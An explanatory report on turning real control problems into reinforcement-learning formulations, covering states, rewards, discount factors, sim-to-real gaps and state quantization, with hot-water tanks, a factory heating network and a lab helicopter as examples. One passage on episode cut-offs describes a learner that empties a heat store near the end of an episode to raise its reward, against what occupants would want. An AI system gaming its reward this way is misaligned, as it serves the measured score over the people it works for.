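# Framing Real Problems as Reinforcement Learning: Quantizing States and Writing Rewards

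## What must be specified before reinforcement learning can start?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, without being shown the right ones. After each action, the situation changes and the program receives a number that rates the result. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. Researchers have used the method to play backgammon and Go, control robots and run heating systems. Each time, someone first had to specify what information the program gets, what it can do, and which results earn which number. The learning algorithm does not change this specification, so more training will not fix an important omission.

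### A tank with a deadline

A domestic hot-water tank is simple enough to show all the parts. In *Deadline-Aware, Energy-Efficient Control of Domestic Immersion Hot Water Heaters*, Khan, Pradeep and Brusey (2026) simulated one with 50 kg of water and an electric heater that is either off or running at 6,000 W. The water has to reach a target temperature by a set time, using as little energy as possible. In their standard case, the water starts at room temperature, 20 °C, and has to reach 60 °C within two hours. The program makes a decision every two minutes, for a total of 60.

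With the paper's values for the heater, the water and the heat loss, the temperature $T$ changes from one step to the next like this:

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + 3.27\,a_t - 0.043\,(T_t - 20)$$

Here $a_t$ is 1 if the heater is on during step $t$ and 0 if it is off. A step of heating adds 3.27 °C, and in every step the water loses 4.3% of its excess over room temperature. Water at 40 °C reaches 42.4 °C after two minutes with the heater on, or falls to 39.1 °C with it off. Timing matters because the excess over room temperature halves in about half an hour, so heat from the first few minutes has mostly gone by the deadline.

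The *state* is the description of the situation that the learner receives before each decision. Khan and colleagues use four numbers: the water temperature, the target, the room temperature and the number of steps left. The *actions* are off and on. A *transition* is the move from one state to the next. In the simulation, the formula above determines the next state exactly, but in a real house somebody may run a bath, so the general theory uses probabilities, where $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

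The *reward* is the number the learner receives after each action. For the tank, there is a penalty of about 0.0127 for each step with the heater on and, at the deadline, a penalty of 0.03 for each degree of difference from the target. Both count as negative rewards, so the best total is the one nearest to zero. Khan and colleagues chose the weights so that the penalty for one more step of heating is smaller than the penalty for one degree of error at the end. If the energy penalty were much larger, the learner could do well by leaving the water cold.

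A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. An ordinary thermostat is one. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, and the aim of learning is a policy with the highest expected return. Later rewards usually count for less. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses weight for each step of delay. For the 60 decisions of the tank, the return from the start is

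$$G_0 = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{59} \gamma^t r_t$$

We can compare three policies with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). Never heating leaves the water at 20 °C and gives a return of −0.03 × 40 = −1.2. The paper's thermostat heats at once and then holds the water near 60 °C. Judging by the paper's energy figures, it needs about 37 steps of heating, for a return of roughly −0.47. Waiting for 43 steps and then heating for the last 17 brings the water to 60.0 °C exactly when it is needed, for a return of −0.22. The program that Khan and colleagues trained also heated just in time. It used 3.23 kWh, equal to 17 steps of heating and 54% less than the thermostat used.

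These parts make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard formal model of such a problem. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists its parts as a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function, a discount factor and a probability distribution over starting states.

### How a table of numbers learns

Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. Its simplest version is a table, with a row for each state and a column for each action, and a rule for changing the entries. The entry $Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The table needs a finite number of rows, so suppose the designer rounds temperatures to whole degrees, though how to round is a separate question. With the target and the room temperature fixed, the 87 temperatures from 10 to 96 °C, 60 possible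 values for the steps left and two actions make 10,440 entries. The heater cannot heat the water above 96 °C, because at that temperature the tank loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it.

After every step the program changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Say the water is at 40 °C with nine steps left, and the program switches the heater on. The water goes to 42.4 °C, which rounds to 42, eight steps remain, and the reward is −0.0127. Suppose the table, partway through learning, holds −0.30 for the action just taken. For the new state it holds −0.20 for on and −0.26 for off. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$:

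$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') = -0.0127 + 0.99 \times (-0.20) = -0.2107$$

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow -0.30 + 0.1 \times (-0.2107 + 0.30) = -0.2911$$

The entry has gone up a little because the step led to a better state than the old estimate implied. The penalty for missing the target did not directly affect this update. It enters the table only at the deadline, then spreads to earlier states through the max term as the program revisits them. This is how Q-learning handles the fact that the action responsible for a reward may have come long before it. *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a section of an online textbook, calls this the credit assignment problem.

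If the program keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the entries for any finite Markov decision process converge to the correct values for the states and rewards in its description. In a grid game from *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, the designer builds each state from the player's two coordinates, whether the player is damaged, and where the prize is, which makes 250 combinations. The learner starts with only 250 state labels and four actions. It has no concept of damage or of a prize, and must discover by trial and error that visiting the repair station is worthwhile.

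### Why temperature may not be enough

The convergence result assumes the *Markov property*, which means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. The simulated tank has this property because its formula uses only the current temperature and action, so it doesn't matter how the water reached 40 °C.

Now suppose the heater responds with a delay, which the simulation leaves out. The element has to warm up first, so the heat from one step reaches the water during the following step:

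$$T_{t+1} = T_t + 3.27\,a_{t-1} - 0.043\,(T_t - 20)$$

When the water is at 59.5 °C with two steps to go, the right action depends on whether the heater was on during the previous step. If it was on, the heat from that step has yet to reach the water. Turning the heater off now gives 59.3 °C at the deadline, and keeping it on overshoots to 62.6 °C, so off is right. If it was off, leaving it off gives 56.2 °C and switching it on gives 59.4 °C, so on is right. A learner that receives only the temperature and the time left has one table row for both situations, so what it learns there is an average of the two, weighted by how often its own recent behaviour produced each one.

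In this case, adding the previous action to the state fixes the problem. With a delay of three steps, the state would need the last three actions, which have eight combinations, so the table would grow eightfold. The state includes the number of steps left for a similar reason. At 40 °C, the best action is off with 50 steps left but on with eight left.

The state for a real tank needs more information. The water is hotter at the top than at the bottom, and sensors capture only part of that variation, a problem called partial observability. In *Direct Load Control of Thermostatically Controlled Loads Based on Sparse Observations* (2017), the state for a 200-litre heater therefore includes timing information, the action the learner requested, the action the heater actually took, and the flow rate and temperature of the water leaving the tank. The Markov property also allows a designer to omit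 information that doesn't help predict what happens next. In the grid game, the state doesn't record the monsters because they appear at random, so one monster's appearance doesn't help predict the next.

### What the designer chooses

Ruelens, Claessens and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Applied to an Electric Water Heater*, ran a learning program on a physical tank in a laboratory. Over 40 days it cut the cost of electricity by 15% compared with a thermostat, or by 28% excluding the first ten days, when the program was still exploring. Nearly every line of their specification differs from that of the simulated problem, although the two problems look much alike.

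| Choice | Khan and colleagues | Ruelens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | Water temperature, target, room temperature, steps left | Day of the week, quarter-hour of the day, eight temperature readings along the tank |
| Actions | Off or on | Off or on, but a backup controller can overrule |
| Time step | 2 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Episode length | 30 to 90 steps | One day |
| Starting states | Water at 10 to 30 °C | Whatever the tank holds when the day begins |
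| Discount factor | The default of the training software | None: a plain sum of costs |
| Reward | Minus energy used, minus the miss at the deadline | Minus the price of the electricity used |

An *episode* is one complete run of the task. Some of these entries depend on the hardware. A fifteen-minute step would be far too coarse for hitting a target temperature in the small simulated tank, because heating for that long would raise the water from 20 °C to about 41 °C. The laboratory tank holds 200 litres and has a heater of about 2.4 kW, so the same step adds only about 2.5 °C. Other entries depend on the household. The laboratory state includes the day and hour because people's hot water use follows daily and weekly patterns, so the time partly substitutes for a forecast. Episode length and starting states limit what the learner can experience. No policy can get from 20 °C to 60 °C in a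 ten-step episode, and a table-based learner that never starts with colder water may never fill in the rows for it.

The laboratory reward has no term for comfort, so on its own it would make never heating the best policy. The backup controller prevents this by forcing the heater on when the stored heat falls too low. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Building Energy Management* (2019) reports that electricity use is the usual reward for water heaters. Something outside the reward therefore often has to guarantee the hot water.

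The discount factor looks like the most technical item in the table, and it is easy to leave at a default. It can still change which policy is best. Go back to the simulated tank, without any delay, and consider a step of heating that comes $i$ steps before the last decision. It costs 0.0127 when it happens. By the deadline 3.27 × 0.957$^i$ degrees of it are left in the water, and at 0.03 per degree that is worth 0.098 × 0.957$^i$, which the discount shrinks by a further $\gamma^i$. As long as the water is still short of the target, heating pays only if

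$$0.098 \times (0.957\,\gamma)^i > 0.0127$$

With no discounting this holds for any $i$ up to 46, so the learner heats for as long as the target requires, which is 17 steps. A smaller $\gamma$ cuts that short:

| Discount factor | Best policy from 20 °C | Water at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heat for the last 17 steps | 60.0 °C |
| 0.99 | Heat for the last 17 steps | 60.0 °C |
| 0.9 | Heat for the last 14 steps | 54.9 °C |
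| 0.5 | Heat for the last 3 steps | 29.4 °C |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, even the ranking of the bad policies flips, and never heating now beats the thermostat, though the physics and the rewards are unchanged. The penalty of 1.2 for stone-cold water shrinks to 0.0024 because it lies 59 steps ahead. The thermostat is penalized for its energy use early, and its discounted penalties total more than 0.1.

Reading the discount as a risk helps explain why. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes one interpretation of $\gamma$ in which the episode has a fixed chance of $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step. For the tank, $\gamma = 0.9$ then means a one-in-ten chance every two minutes that the task stops and nobody checks the water. Heating late and falling short is sensible under that assumption, but the assumption is wrong for a household that will certainly want hot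 water in two hours. The meaning of $\gamma$ also depends on the time step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward an hour away keeps 74% of its weight with two-minute steps and 96% with 15-minute steps.

A designer can try four discount factors and compare the resulting temperatures, but has no similarly short list of states or rewards to try. The delayed heater needed a state variable that a designer would not have known was missing from looking at a thermometer, and the laboratory reward made sense only because a separate controller kept the water warm. The rest of this report therefore examines the state and the reward most closely.

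## Why do real problems fit this form badly?

The simulated tank was an easy case because the learner needed only four numbers to know everything that mattered, each step of heating warmed the water at once, the deadline ended the task, and the formula for the temperature never changed. Few real problems meet all of these conditions. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles to using the method outside research settings. Several concern the learning itself, such as how to learn from few trials or from old records. Others concern the description of the problem, including variables that nobody measures, delays, and rewards that combine several aims or that nobody has specified. The paper adds that good simulators of real systems are rare.

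### Hidden variables and delays

Sensors on a machine rarely record the wear on a motor or the build-up in a pipe, and a recommender system cannot observe what its user is thinking. The formal model for such cases is the *partially observable Markov decision process*. It separates the true state $s$ from the observation $x$ and adds the probability $O(x \mid s)$ of each observation in each state. The learner receives only $x$, and the Markov property can fail for $x$ even though it still holds for $s$.

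Suppose the insulation of the simulated tank gets damp, and the water loses 6% of its excess over room temperature in each step instead of 4.3%. The agent can't detect this from the four numbers in the state, so the old policy still heats for the last 17 steps, and the water reaches 55.5 °C instead of 60 °C. The damp tank needs 21 or 22 steps of heating.

A learner that also received the previous temperature and action could tell the sound tank from the damp one. With the heater off, the sound tank cools from 40 °C to 39.1 °C in two minutes, and the damp one cools to 38.8 °C. If the designer rounds to whole degrees, though, both readings become 39 and the difference disappears. Designers often add this kind of history. A well-known program for Atari video games received the last four frames of the screen, because a single frame doesn't show which way things are moving. Another option is a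 recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next.

Delays create hidden variables too, as the slow heating element did. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, measured the effect of delays on two learning algorithms in four simulated tasks, which ranged from swinging up a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure walk. Performance fell as they delayed actions or observations by up to 20 steps. Most tasks could tolerate reward delays of up to about 100 steps before performance suffered badly, although the humanoid got worse sooner. They suggest that an algorithm can still credit a late reward to the action that produced it. A late observation does more damage because the learner responds to a situation that has already passed.

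A designer therefore has more reason to worry about delayed effects of actions, which require extra variables in the state, than about delayed rewards. But 100 steps is not long in some applications, such as recommender systems, where the result that matters may take weeks to appear.

### Competing aims and tasks without an end

The owner of a system usually wants several things from it and may not know all of them in advance. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a team trains a learner on one measure, then discovers others that it also has to protect. The usual answer is a weighted sum of the separate rewards:

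$$r(s,a) = \sum_{j} \alpha_j\, r_j(s,a)$$

In the 2020 experiments, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues combined a reward for the task with a reward for respecting each safety limit. As they raised the weight on safety, the learners soon took the limits into account, but too much weight ruined their performance on the task. No weight is mathematically correct, because the choice depends on how much of one aim the owner would give up for another. The researchers recommend reporting each part of the reward separately, because two policies with the same total can make very different compromises.

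The tank's deadline also settled when to stop counting rewards. Traffic control and data-centre cooling, two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), go on indefinitely, so a plain sum of rewards may grow without limit. The designer can discount later rewards, or aim for the highest average reward per step:

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right]$$

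Training usually still needs episodes, so the designer cuts the task at some arbitrary point, which can affect the result. For example, if a learner can detect that the end is near, it can increase its reward by emptying a heat store, because leftover heat earns no reward, even though people in a real building would want that heat the next morning.

### Changing equipment and imperfect simulators

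Damp insulation can enter the problem in several ways, though the water in a damp tank ends up at 55.5 °C in each. If the damp develops over months, the transition probabilities drift and a policy that used to work slowly gets worse. If it varies from house to house, it appears as random variation to a learner that controls many tanks. If the designer's simulation uses a loss of 4.3% and the real tank loses 6%, the simulator is wrong from the start.

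In a 2020 study, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained policies on standard simulated bodies and then changed physical values such as the length of a pole or the friction of a joint. In many cases the policy failed completely. They also tried varying these values during training, which slowed learning more as the range of values widened.

Engineers often accept that drawback and use this method, called domain randomization, to prepare a policy for a machine they can't model exactly. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Experiment Design in Parameter Identification of Mechatronic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a small laboratory helicopter whose inertia, damping and thrust per volt are uncertain. The simulator draws new values for every episode, within 30% of the nominal ones. This only helps with errors that the designer thought to vary, so it won't make up for a delay that the simulator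 leaves out.

### A factory heating network

All of these difficulties occur together in the heating network at the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines a learning program that ran this network. Two units burn gas to produce both heat and electricity, and a boiler produces only heat. A storage tank can take in heat and release it later, while a second, passive tank sits between the producers and the users. The water at the top of the passive tank should reach 70 °C when the factory is producing and 55 °C when the network only serves the building. Electricity prices vary during the day, so a good controller would run the two gas units when electricity is expensive and store any heat that nobody needs yet.

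The state contained the temperatures at three heights in each tank, the total demand for heat, the factory's operating modes, the electricity demand of its other processes, and current energy prices. It also included which components were running and how long the two gas units had been on. But three readings are too few to determine accurately how much heat a tank holds. The designers also left out forecasts of demand and prices, which would have been available, because many ordinary plants would not have them.

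Each of the four controllable components had three settings, which makes 3⁴ = 81 possible actions. The boiler and the gas units could be off or run at one of two temperatures, and the storage tank could charge, discharge or idle. The real equipment accepts a continuous range of temperatures, so allowing only two gave up some policies in return for steadier operation. The software also prevented the learner from stopping a gas unit within three hours of starting it.

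The reward was a weighted sum that counted electricity, gas and maintenance in money. Missed temperatures, switching components on, running the gas units too briefly and ending an episode early have no natural price, so the designers gave each a weight and used the existing rule-based controller as a reference.

The learner made a decision every 180 seconds, or 480 times a day. Lademann and colleagues note that nobody checked whether this was often enough to capture the behaviour of the system. With steps this short, $\gamma = 0.99$ would reduce the weight of a reward one day away to 0.8%, leaving the learner little reason to store heat for tomorrow. Keeping half the weight after a day requires a $\gamma$ of about 0.9986, and keeping half after a week requires about 0.9998. The designers trained the learner on seven-day episodes to include the weekly pattern of demand, and chose the discount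 factor by an automatic search.

The program learned in a simulation and then ran the plant for three days. The table compares it with the rule-based controller.

| Measure | Simulation, 90 days: rules | Simulation, 90 days: learner | Plant, 3 days: rules | Plant, 3 days: learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
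| Typical run of the gas units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the learner cut costs by 18% and kept the water slightly closer to its target. On the plant, its costs were slightly higher than the rules' and its total penalty was three times as large, mainly because of the cold water. Lademann and colleagues attribute the worse performance to the simulated dynamics. The designers had calibrated the simulator with measurements from the plant, and over a two-day check its totals were within 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. But a simulator can get the energy totals nearly right and still be wrong about the temperature at the top of one tank, which is where the learner did worst.

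The learner also made little use of changing prices, either in simulation or on the plant. It kept switching the storage tank between charging and discharging, and never used the second gas unit. Lademann and colleagues give three explanations, which they regard as connected. Without forecasts, the learner could not anticipate good prices. The reward weights, together with the delay before stored heat saves money, may have given the learner too little incentive to pursue long-term savings. The discount factor also gave too little weight to the future. All three are plausible, but the paper does not test them separately, for example by adding forecasts and retraining.

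Three days is also a short run. The experimenters controlled the heat demand and the factory's electricity use, but they couldn't give both controllers the same starting temperatures. Starting with a full store saves gas, which affects the result far more over three days than over 90. The difference in starting temperatures probably doesn't explain the cold water, though. If the shortfall is a simple average, the extra 2.4 °C over 72 hours is equivalent to water 15 °C too cold for more than eleven hours. It is harder to compare the plant directly with the simulation. Even the rule-based controller lost about 32 points of reward a day on the plant, against 20 in simulation, so the two periods were not equally demanding.

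The third row of the table is an exception to the general pattern. Lademann and colleagues count wear among the measures on which the learner did less well on the plant, but its gas units ran almost as long at a time there as under the rules. Their runs became much shorter only in simulation, where the total reward still improved. The public dataset *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* contains results from both settings and 16 months of demand and price data.

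### Changing the formulation of a helicopter task

In *The Crucial Role of Problem Formulation in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Schäfer, Krau and colleagues (2025) ran the missing kind of experiment, in which only the formulation changes, on a much smaller machine. Their laboratory helicopter is a beam with two rotors, and the beam can only tilt up and down. The state is the current tilt, the change since the last step and the target tilt. The action is a voltage between −24 and 24 V, chosen ten times a second, and the reward is minus the distance from the target. The test lasts 80 seconds, and the target changes every 10 seconds, ranging from −40° to 40°. Holding the beam level throughout would miss the target by 16° on average. Schäfer and colleagues set 4° as the standard for success.

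In their baseline, the learner trained on that same sequence of targets, always started level and worked in volts. The new formulation made four changes:

- It normalized the numbers, so that tilts, speeds and voltages all ran roughly from −1 to 1.
- It started the beam at a random tilt.
- It gave the target a 1% chance of changing at each step.
- It extended episodes from 80 seconds to 100,000, enough for the whole of training if the beam never tipped too far.

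The random targets also removed a hidden variable. Under the fixed schedule, the next change depended on the time since the last one, which the state did not include. With a 1% chance of a change at every step, that time no longer affects when the next change happens.

Schäfer and colleagues trained each version ten times in simulation, for a million steps, and tested every run on the same sequence. The learning algorithm and its default settings stayed the same.

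| Formulation | Runs reaching 4° | Final average miss | Average voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 of 10 | 6.9° | 2.8 V |
| Baseline with random targets | 1 of 10 | 6.4° | 2.8 V |
| Baseline with long episodes | 3 of 10 | 5.5° | 3.2 V |
| Baseline with random starts | 4 of 10 | 4.8° | 3.4 V |
| Baseline with normalization | 10 of 10 | 2.9° | 8.8 V |
| All four changes | 10 of 10 | 3.05° | 21.47 V |
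| All except normalization | 6 of 10 | 3.7° | 3.8 V |
| All four, plus a penalty on voltage swings | 10 of 10 | 3.08° | 4.29 V |

Normalization accounts for most of the improvement. On its own, it brought all ten runs to the standard after 63,000 steps on average, and adding the other three changes reduced that to 40,000. That difference is too small to count by Schäfer and colleagues' own rule for comparing results, and the final accuracy was no better, although they conclude that the combination works best.

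The successful policy would have caused heavy wear on a real machine. Its motors averaged 21.47 V and ran close to full power most of the time, because the reward did not account for wear and simulated motors do not wear out. Schäfer and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from the reward equal to 0.25 times the standard deviation of the normalized voltage over the last second. The average voltage fell to 4.29 V, and accuracy hardly changed. The baseline policy averaged only 2.8 V, but it often missed the target.

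They also trained the penalized version from scratch on the real device. It reached the 4° standard after 200,000 steps, about five and a half hours of operation, and finished with an average miss of 3.58°. That was a single run, so it shows that training on the hardware can work but not how reliably.

### Formulation or algorithm?

The algorithm stayed the same, so the differences in the helicopter table come from the formulation. The voltage penalty changes which policy is best, so even a perfect algorithm would produce a different policy with it. Random starts, random targets and long episodes mainly change what the learner experiences during training.

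Normalization only expresses the same tilts and voltages in different units, so the best policy stays the same. It probably had a large effect because the algorithm, proximal policy optimization, begins with random actions that vary by about one unit. In the baseline, one unit is 1 V, which barely moves the beam, but after normalization it is 24 V. The baseline therefore failed because its units were a poor match for the algorithm's default settings. Changing those settings could also have fixed the problem, so the experiment doesn't prove that tuning the algorithm would have been useless.

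The factory learner used a version of the same algorithm, but the evidence there is weaker. Nobody varied one choice at a time, so it is unknown how much of the lost performance came from each. The specification would still limit a better algorithm, which could not respond to a forecast it never received and, if trained with the same reward weights, would only optimize the same compromise more effectively.

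### How far the two cases apply

Both machines follow well-understood physics and stood in research facilities, where mistakes were tolerable. At the factory, a backup controller took over whenever the water left its permitted range. The two cases show that an algorithm can fail because of how the problem was described, and that a calibrated simulator does not guarantee success on the real plant. They do not show how common either failure is.

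Simulators have worked better in robotics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2025) surveys work that had at least some success on real robots. In many of the most mature projects, especially for walking and navigation, the policy learned entirely in simulation and then worked on the robot without further training. Tang and colleagues point out that the physics of these tasks is fairly stable and easy to simulate, and that designers can give useful rewards along the way. They found far fewer successes where robots have to deal with people, whose behaviour is hard to simulate. A survey of successes can't show how often the approach fails, but this one does show that the factory's result isn't a general rule.

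Medicine fits the form worse than either machine does. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that a treatment's effects may take hours or months to appear, that patients respond differently, and that doctors have to balance how aggressive a treatment is against how well the patient tolerates it. These mismatches are familiar, but a hospital also can't repeat a patient's illness ten times with different reward functions. Sepsis researchers, for example, have had to compare their choices of state and reward using records of past treatments.

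## How is a continuous state reduced to a finite number of cells?

The table in Q-learning needs a row for every state, but a temperature can take infinitely many values. A real thermometer has limited precision, which makes the table finite but not practical. One that reads to 0.01 °C has 8,601 possible readings between 10 and 96 °C. With 60 values for the steps left and two actions, the table for the hot-water tank would need just over a million entries. Most would get few visits or none, and anything the program learned at 40.00 °C would not change the entry for 40.01 °C.

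That lack of sharing is a problem even when the state is already discrete. *Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* (2026) notes that engineers often treat whole-number states, such as queue length, as continuous so that a method can use the fact that neighbouring values are similar. *Quantization* is the simplest way to get some sharing. It replaces a continuous quantity with one of finitely many values, so all states in the same *cell* share one row of the table.

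### Uniform grids

A uniform grid divides the range of each variable into $N$ intervals of equal width $w$. A measurement $x$ falls into interval number

$$i = \left\lfloor \frac{x - x_{\min}}{w} \right\rfloor, \qquad w = \frac{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}{N}$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and the intervals are numbered from 0. With 43 intervals between 10 and 96 °C, each is 2 °C wide. Water at 42.4 °C gives (42.4 − 10) / 2 = 16.2, so it belongs to interval 16, which runs from 42 to 44 °C. Readings outside the range usually go into the nearest end interval.

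With several variables, the program combines the interval numbers into one row number:

$$\text{cell} = i_1 + N_1 i_2 + N_1 N_2\, i_3 + \dots$$

This works like the digits of an ordinary number, except that each position can have its own base. The number of cells is the product $N_1 N_2 N_3 \cdots$, so it grows quickly as variables are added.

Designers still use such grids. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) describes a table-based learner that chooses treatments for high blood pressure. It sorts systolic pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, into ten intervals in steps of 10 mmHg. It also uses three levels of medication, three ranges for the weeks spent on the current drug, and four ranges for how far the pressure has fallen since the start, which makes 10 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 360 cells. According to the paper, the last variable is critical. A patient at 150 mmHg may have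 started at 180 and be responding well, or may have started at 152 and not be responding at all. Without that variable, the learner could not tell these patients apart and learned useless policies, which a finer grid for the current pressure would not have fixed.

Equal widths also put boundaries in arbitrary places. Pressures of 149 and 151 mmHg fall into different cells, so what the learner finds out about one doesn't carry over to the other, yet it treats 141 and 149 as identical. In the tank, 2 °C intervals also violate the Markov property. With the heater off, water at 43.9 °C cools to 42.9 °C and stays in its interval, but water at 42.5 °C cools to 41.5 °C and leaves it. The learner receives the same state and takes the same action in both cases, but the next state depends on the exact temperature, which the grid has discarded.

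### Hand-made cells for a balancing pole

A designer who knows the task can use narrow cells where small differences matter and wide ones elsewhere. The standard example is a cart on a short track with a pole hinged on top. A controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force many times a second. An attempt ends when the pole tips too far or the cart reaches the end of the track. Donald Michie and Roger Chambers built BOXES, a learner for this task, in 1968.

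Politis and Licata (1983), in *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars*, describe how BOXES works. Each cell, or box, holds one instruction, left or right, which is random at first. When the system fails, each box it entered records the time from entry to failure, then reverses its instruction. Once the system has entered a box on two attempts, the box has a time for each direction and keeps the direction with the longer time. After about 100 attempts in simulation, the pole stayed up for 4,000 steps on average. But BOXES learns only when it fails, so it learns more slowly as it gets better.

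Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, kept the cells and changed the learning. Their program also stores a prediction $p$ for each cell, which becomes more negative as the cell proves to be closer to failure. After each step it computes

$$\hat r_t = r_t + \gamma\, p_t - p_{t-1}$$

where $r_t$ is −1 at failure and 0 otherwise. Moving into a cell with a worse prediction therefore acts as a penalty immediately, long before the pole falls. Selfridge, Sutton and Barto, in *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, report that this learner typically needed about 70 attempts before one lasted 10,000 steps, or a little over three minutes.

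The program divides the four variables into 162 cells. A course report, *Q-learning with Look-up Table and Recurrent Neural Networks as a Controller*, reprints a routine credited to Sutton and Anderson that contains every boundary:

| Variable | Limits | Boundaries inside the limits | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart position (m) | −2.4 to 2.4 | −0.8, 0.8 | 3 |
| Cart velocity (m/s) | none | −0.5, 0.5 | 3 |
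| Pole angle (degrees) | −12 to 12 | −6, −1, 0, 1, 6 | 6 |
| Pole angular velocity (degrees/s) | none | −50, 50 | 3 |

Suppose the cart is 1.0 m right of centre and moving left at 0.2 m/s, while the pole leans 2° to the right and swings back at 10° per second. The routine builds the cell number one variable at a time:

1. A position of 1.0 m is above 0.8, so it is in interval 2. The total is 2.
2. A velocity of −0.2 m/s is in interval 1, which adds 3 × 1. The total is 5.
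3. An angle of 2° is in interval 4, which adds 9 × 4. The total is 41.
4. An angular velocity of −10° per second is in interval 1, which adds 54 × 1. The total is 95.

The cells run from 0 to 161, and the program now looks up its instruction in cell 95.

The angle intervals are narrowest near upright, with a boundary at exactly 0°, where the useful direction of push often changes. But cell 95 contains very different situations. With the cart as before, a pole at 5.9° tipping outwards at 49° per second needs a push to the right, which brings the cart back under it. A pole at 1.1° swinging left at 49° per second needs a push to the left. This is *state aliasing*, in which the learner cannot distinguish situations that call for different actions. The damage is limited here because neither pole stays in the cell for long. After one 0.02-second step, they are at about 6.9° and 0.1°, in different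 cells.

The cell boundaries also limit which rewards the learner can respond to. Selfridge and colleagues added a small penalty for keeping the pole within 1° of vertical, which is the natural place to balance it. The learner cut the time it spent there from 22% to 8%. The penalized region matched the cell boundaries at −1° and 1°. If the penalty had applied within 3°, the cells from 1° to 6° would have mixed penalized and unpenalized angles, and the learner could not have distinguished between them.

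Even with good cells, learning can fail. The course report tested ordinary Q-learning on the same 162 cells and counted a million steps without a fall as success. One setting succeeded after about 146 attempts, but of the 81 combinations of nine learning rates and nine discount factors, only 14 succeeded.

Early on, Politis and Licata reported an error in the program behind the 1983 result and said that, after they corrected it, the pole hit its limits within a single step. They then used a 10-metre pole, which the learner balanced. A later simulation in *A Hardware Efficient Implementation of a Boxes Reinforcement Learning System* (Hu and Fellman, 1994) closely matched the published performance, so the claimed error probably doesn't undermine the main result.

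The more lasting objection is that someone had to find these boundaries. Hu and Fellman say that Barto and colleagues tuned them for one system, and that tuning by hand is not feasible in general. *Adaptive Range Coding* notes that the ranges Barto published in 1982 and 1983 differ, although the task was the same.

### Letting recorded data place the cells

Clustering removes some of that manual work. The most common method, *k*-means, needs a set of recorded states and a chosen number of cells, $k$. It places $k$ centres, often at randomly chosen records. It then assigns each record to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its records, repeating these two steps until nothing changes. Each resulting group is a cell, and a new state goes to the cell with the nearest centre. Researchers studying sepsis treatment used clustering to sort patients' conditions into 750 cells.

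Which centre is nearest depends on the units. Suppose a patient has a systolic pressure of 150 mmHg and an HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, of 7%. One centre is at 140 mmHg and 7%, and another is at 150 mmHg and 11%. In raw numbers the patient is 10 units from the first and 4 from the second, so the method groups the patient with people whose diabetes is badly out of control. If the designer first divides each variable by its typical spread, say 15 mmHg and 1.5 percentage points, the distances become 0.67 and 2.67, and the method assigns the patient to the first centre instead. Dividing by the spread is also a choice, since it implies that typical variation in one variable matters as much as typical variation in another.

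Clustering also ignores actions and rewards. It puts more centres where records are plentiful, so a rare emergency can end up in a cell with much milder cases. Different random starting centres may produce different cells from the same records.

Hashing needs no records in advance. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) applies SimHash, which draws random planes through the space of measurements and gives each state one binary digit per plane, depending on which side the state lies. Ten planes give a ten-digit code, and states with the same code share a bucket. The program creates a bucket only when it first encounters a state with that code. States that point in similar directions tend to get the same code, but the random planes, like cluster boundaries, are not chosen according to which actions are best.

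### Tile coding

Cells would be less wasteful if learning in one also updated its neighbours. Hu and Fellman tried this on the pole-balancing task. Their program read a cell by adding its entry to those of the adjacent cells, and it applied each update to all of them. Together with their other changes, this made learning three to four times faster (they give both figures).

*Tile coding* gets the sharing from several overlapping grids, each shifted by a fraction of a cell. A state lies in exactly one tile of each grid. Every tile holds a weight for each action, and the estimated value is the sum of the weights:

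$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\big[c_j(s),\,a\big]$$

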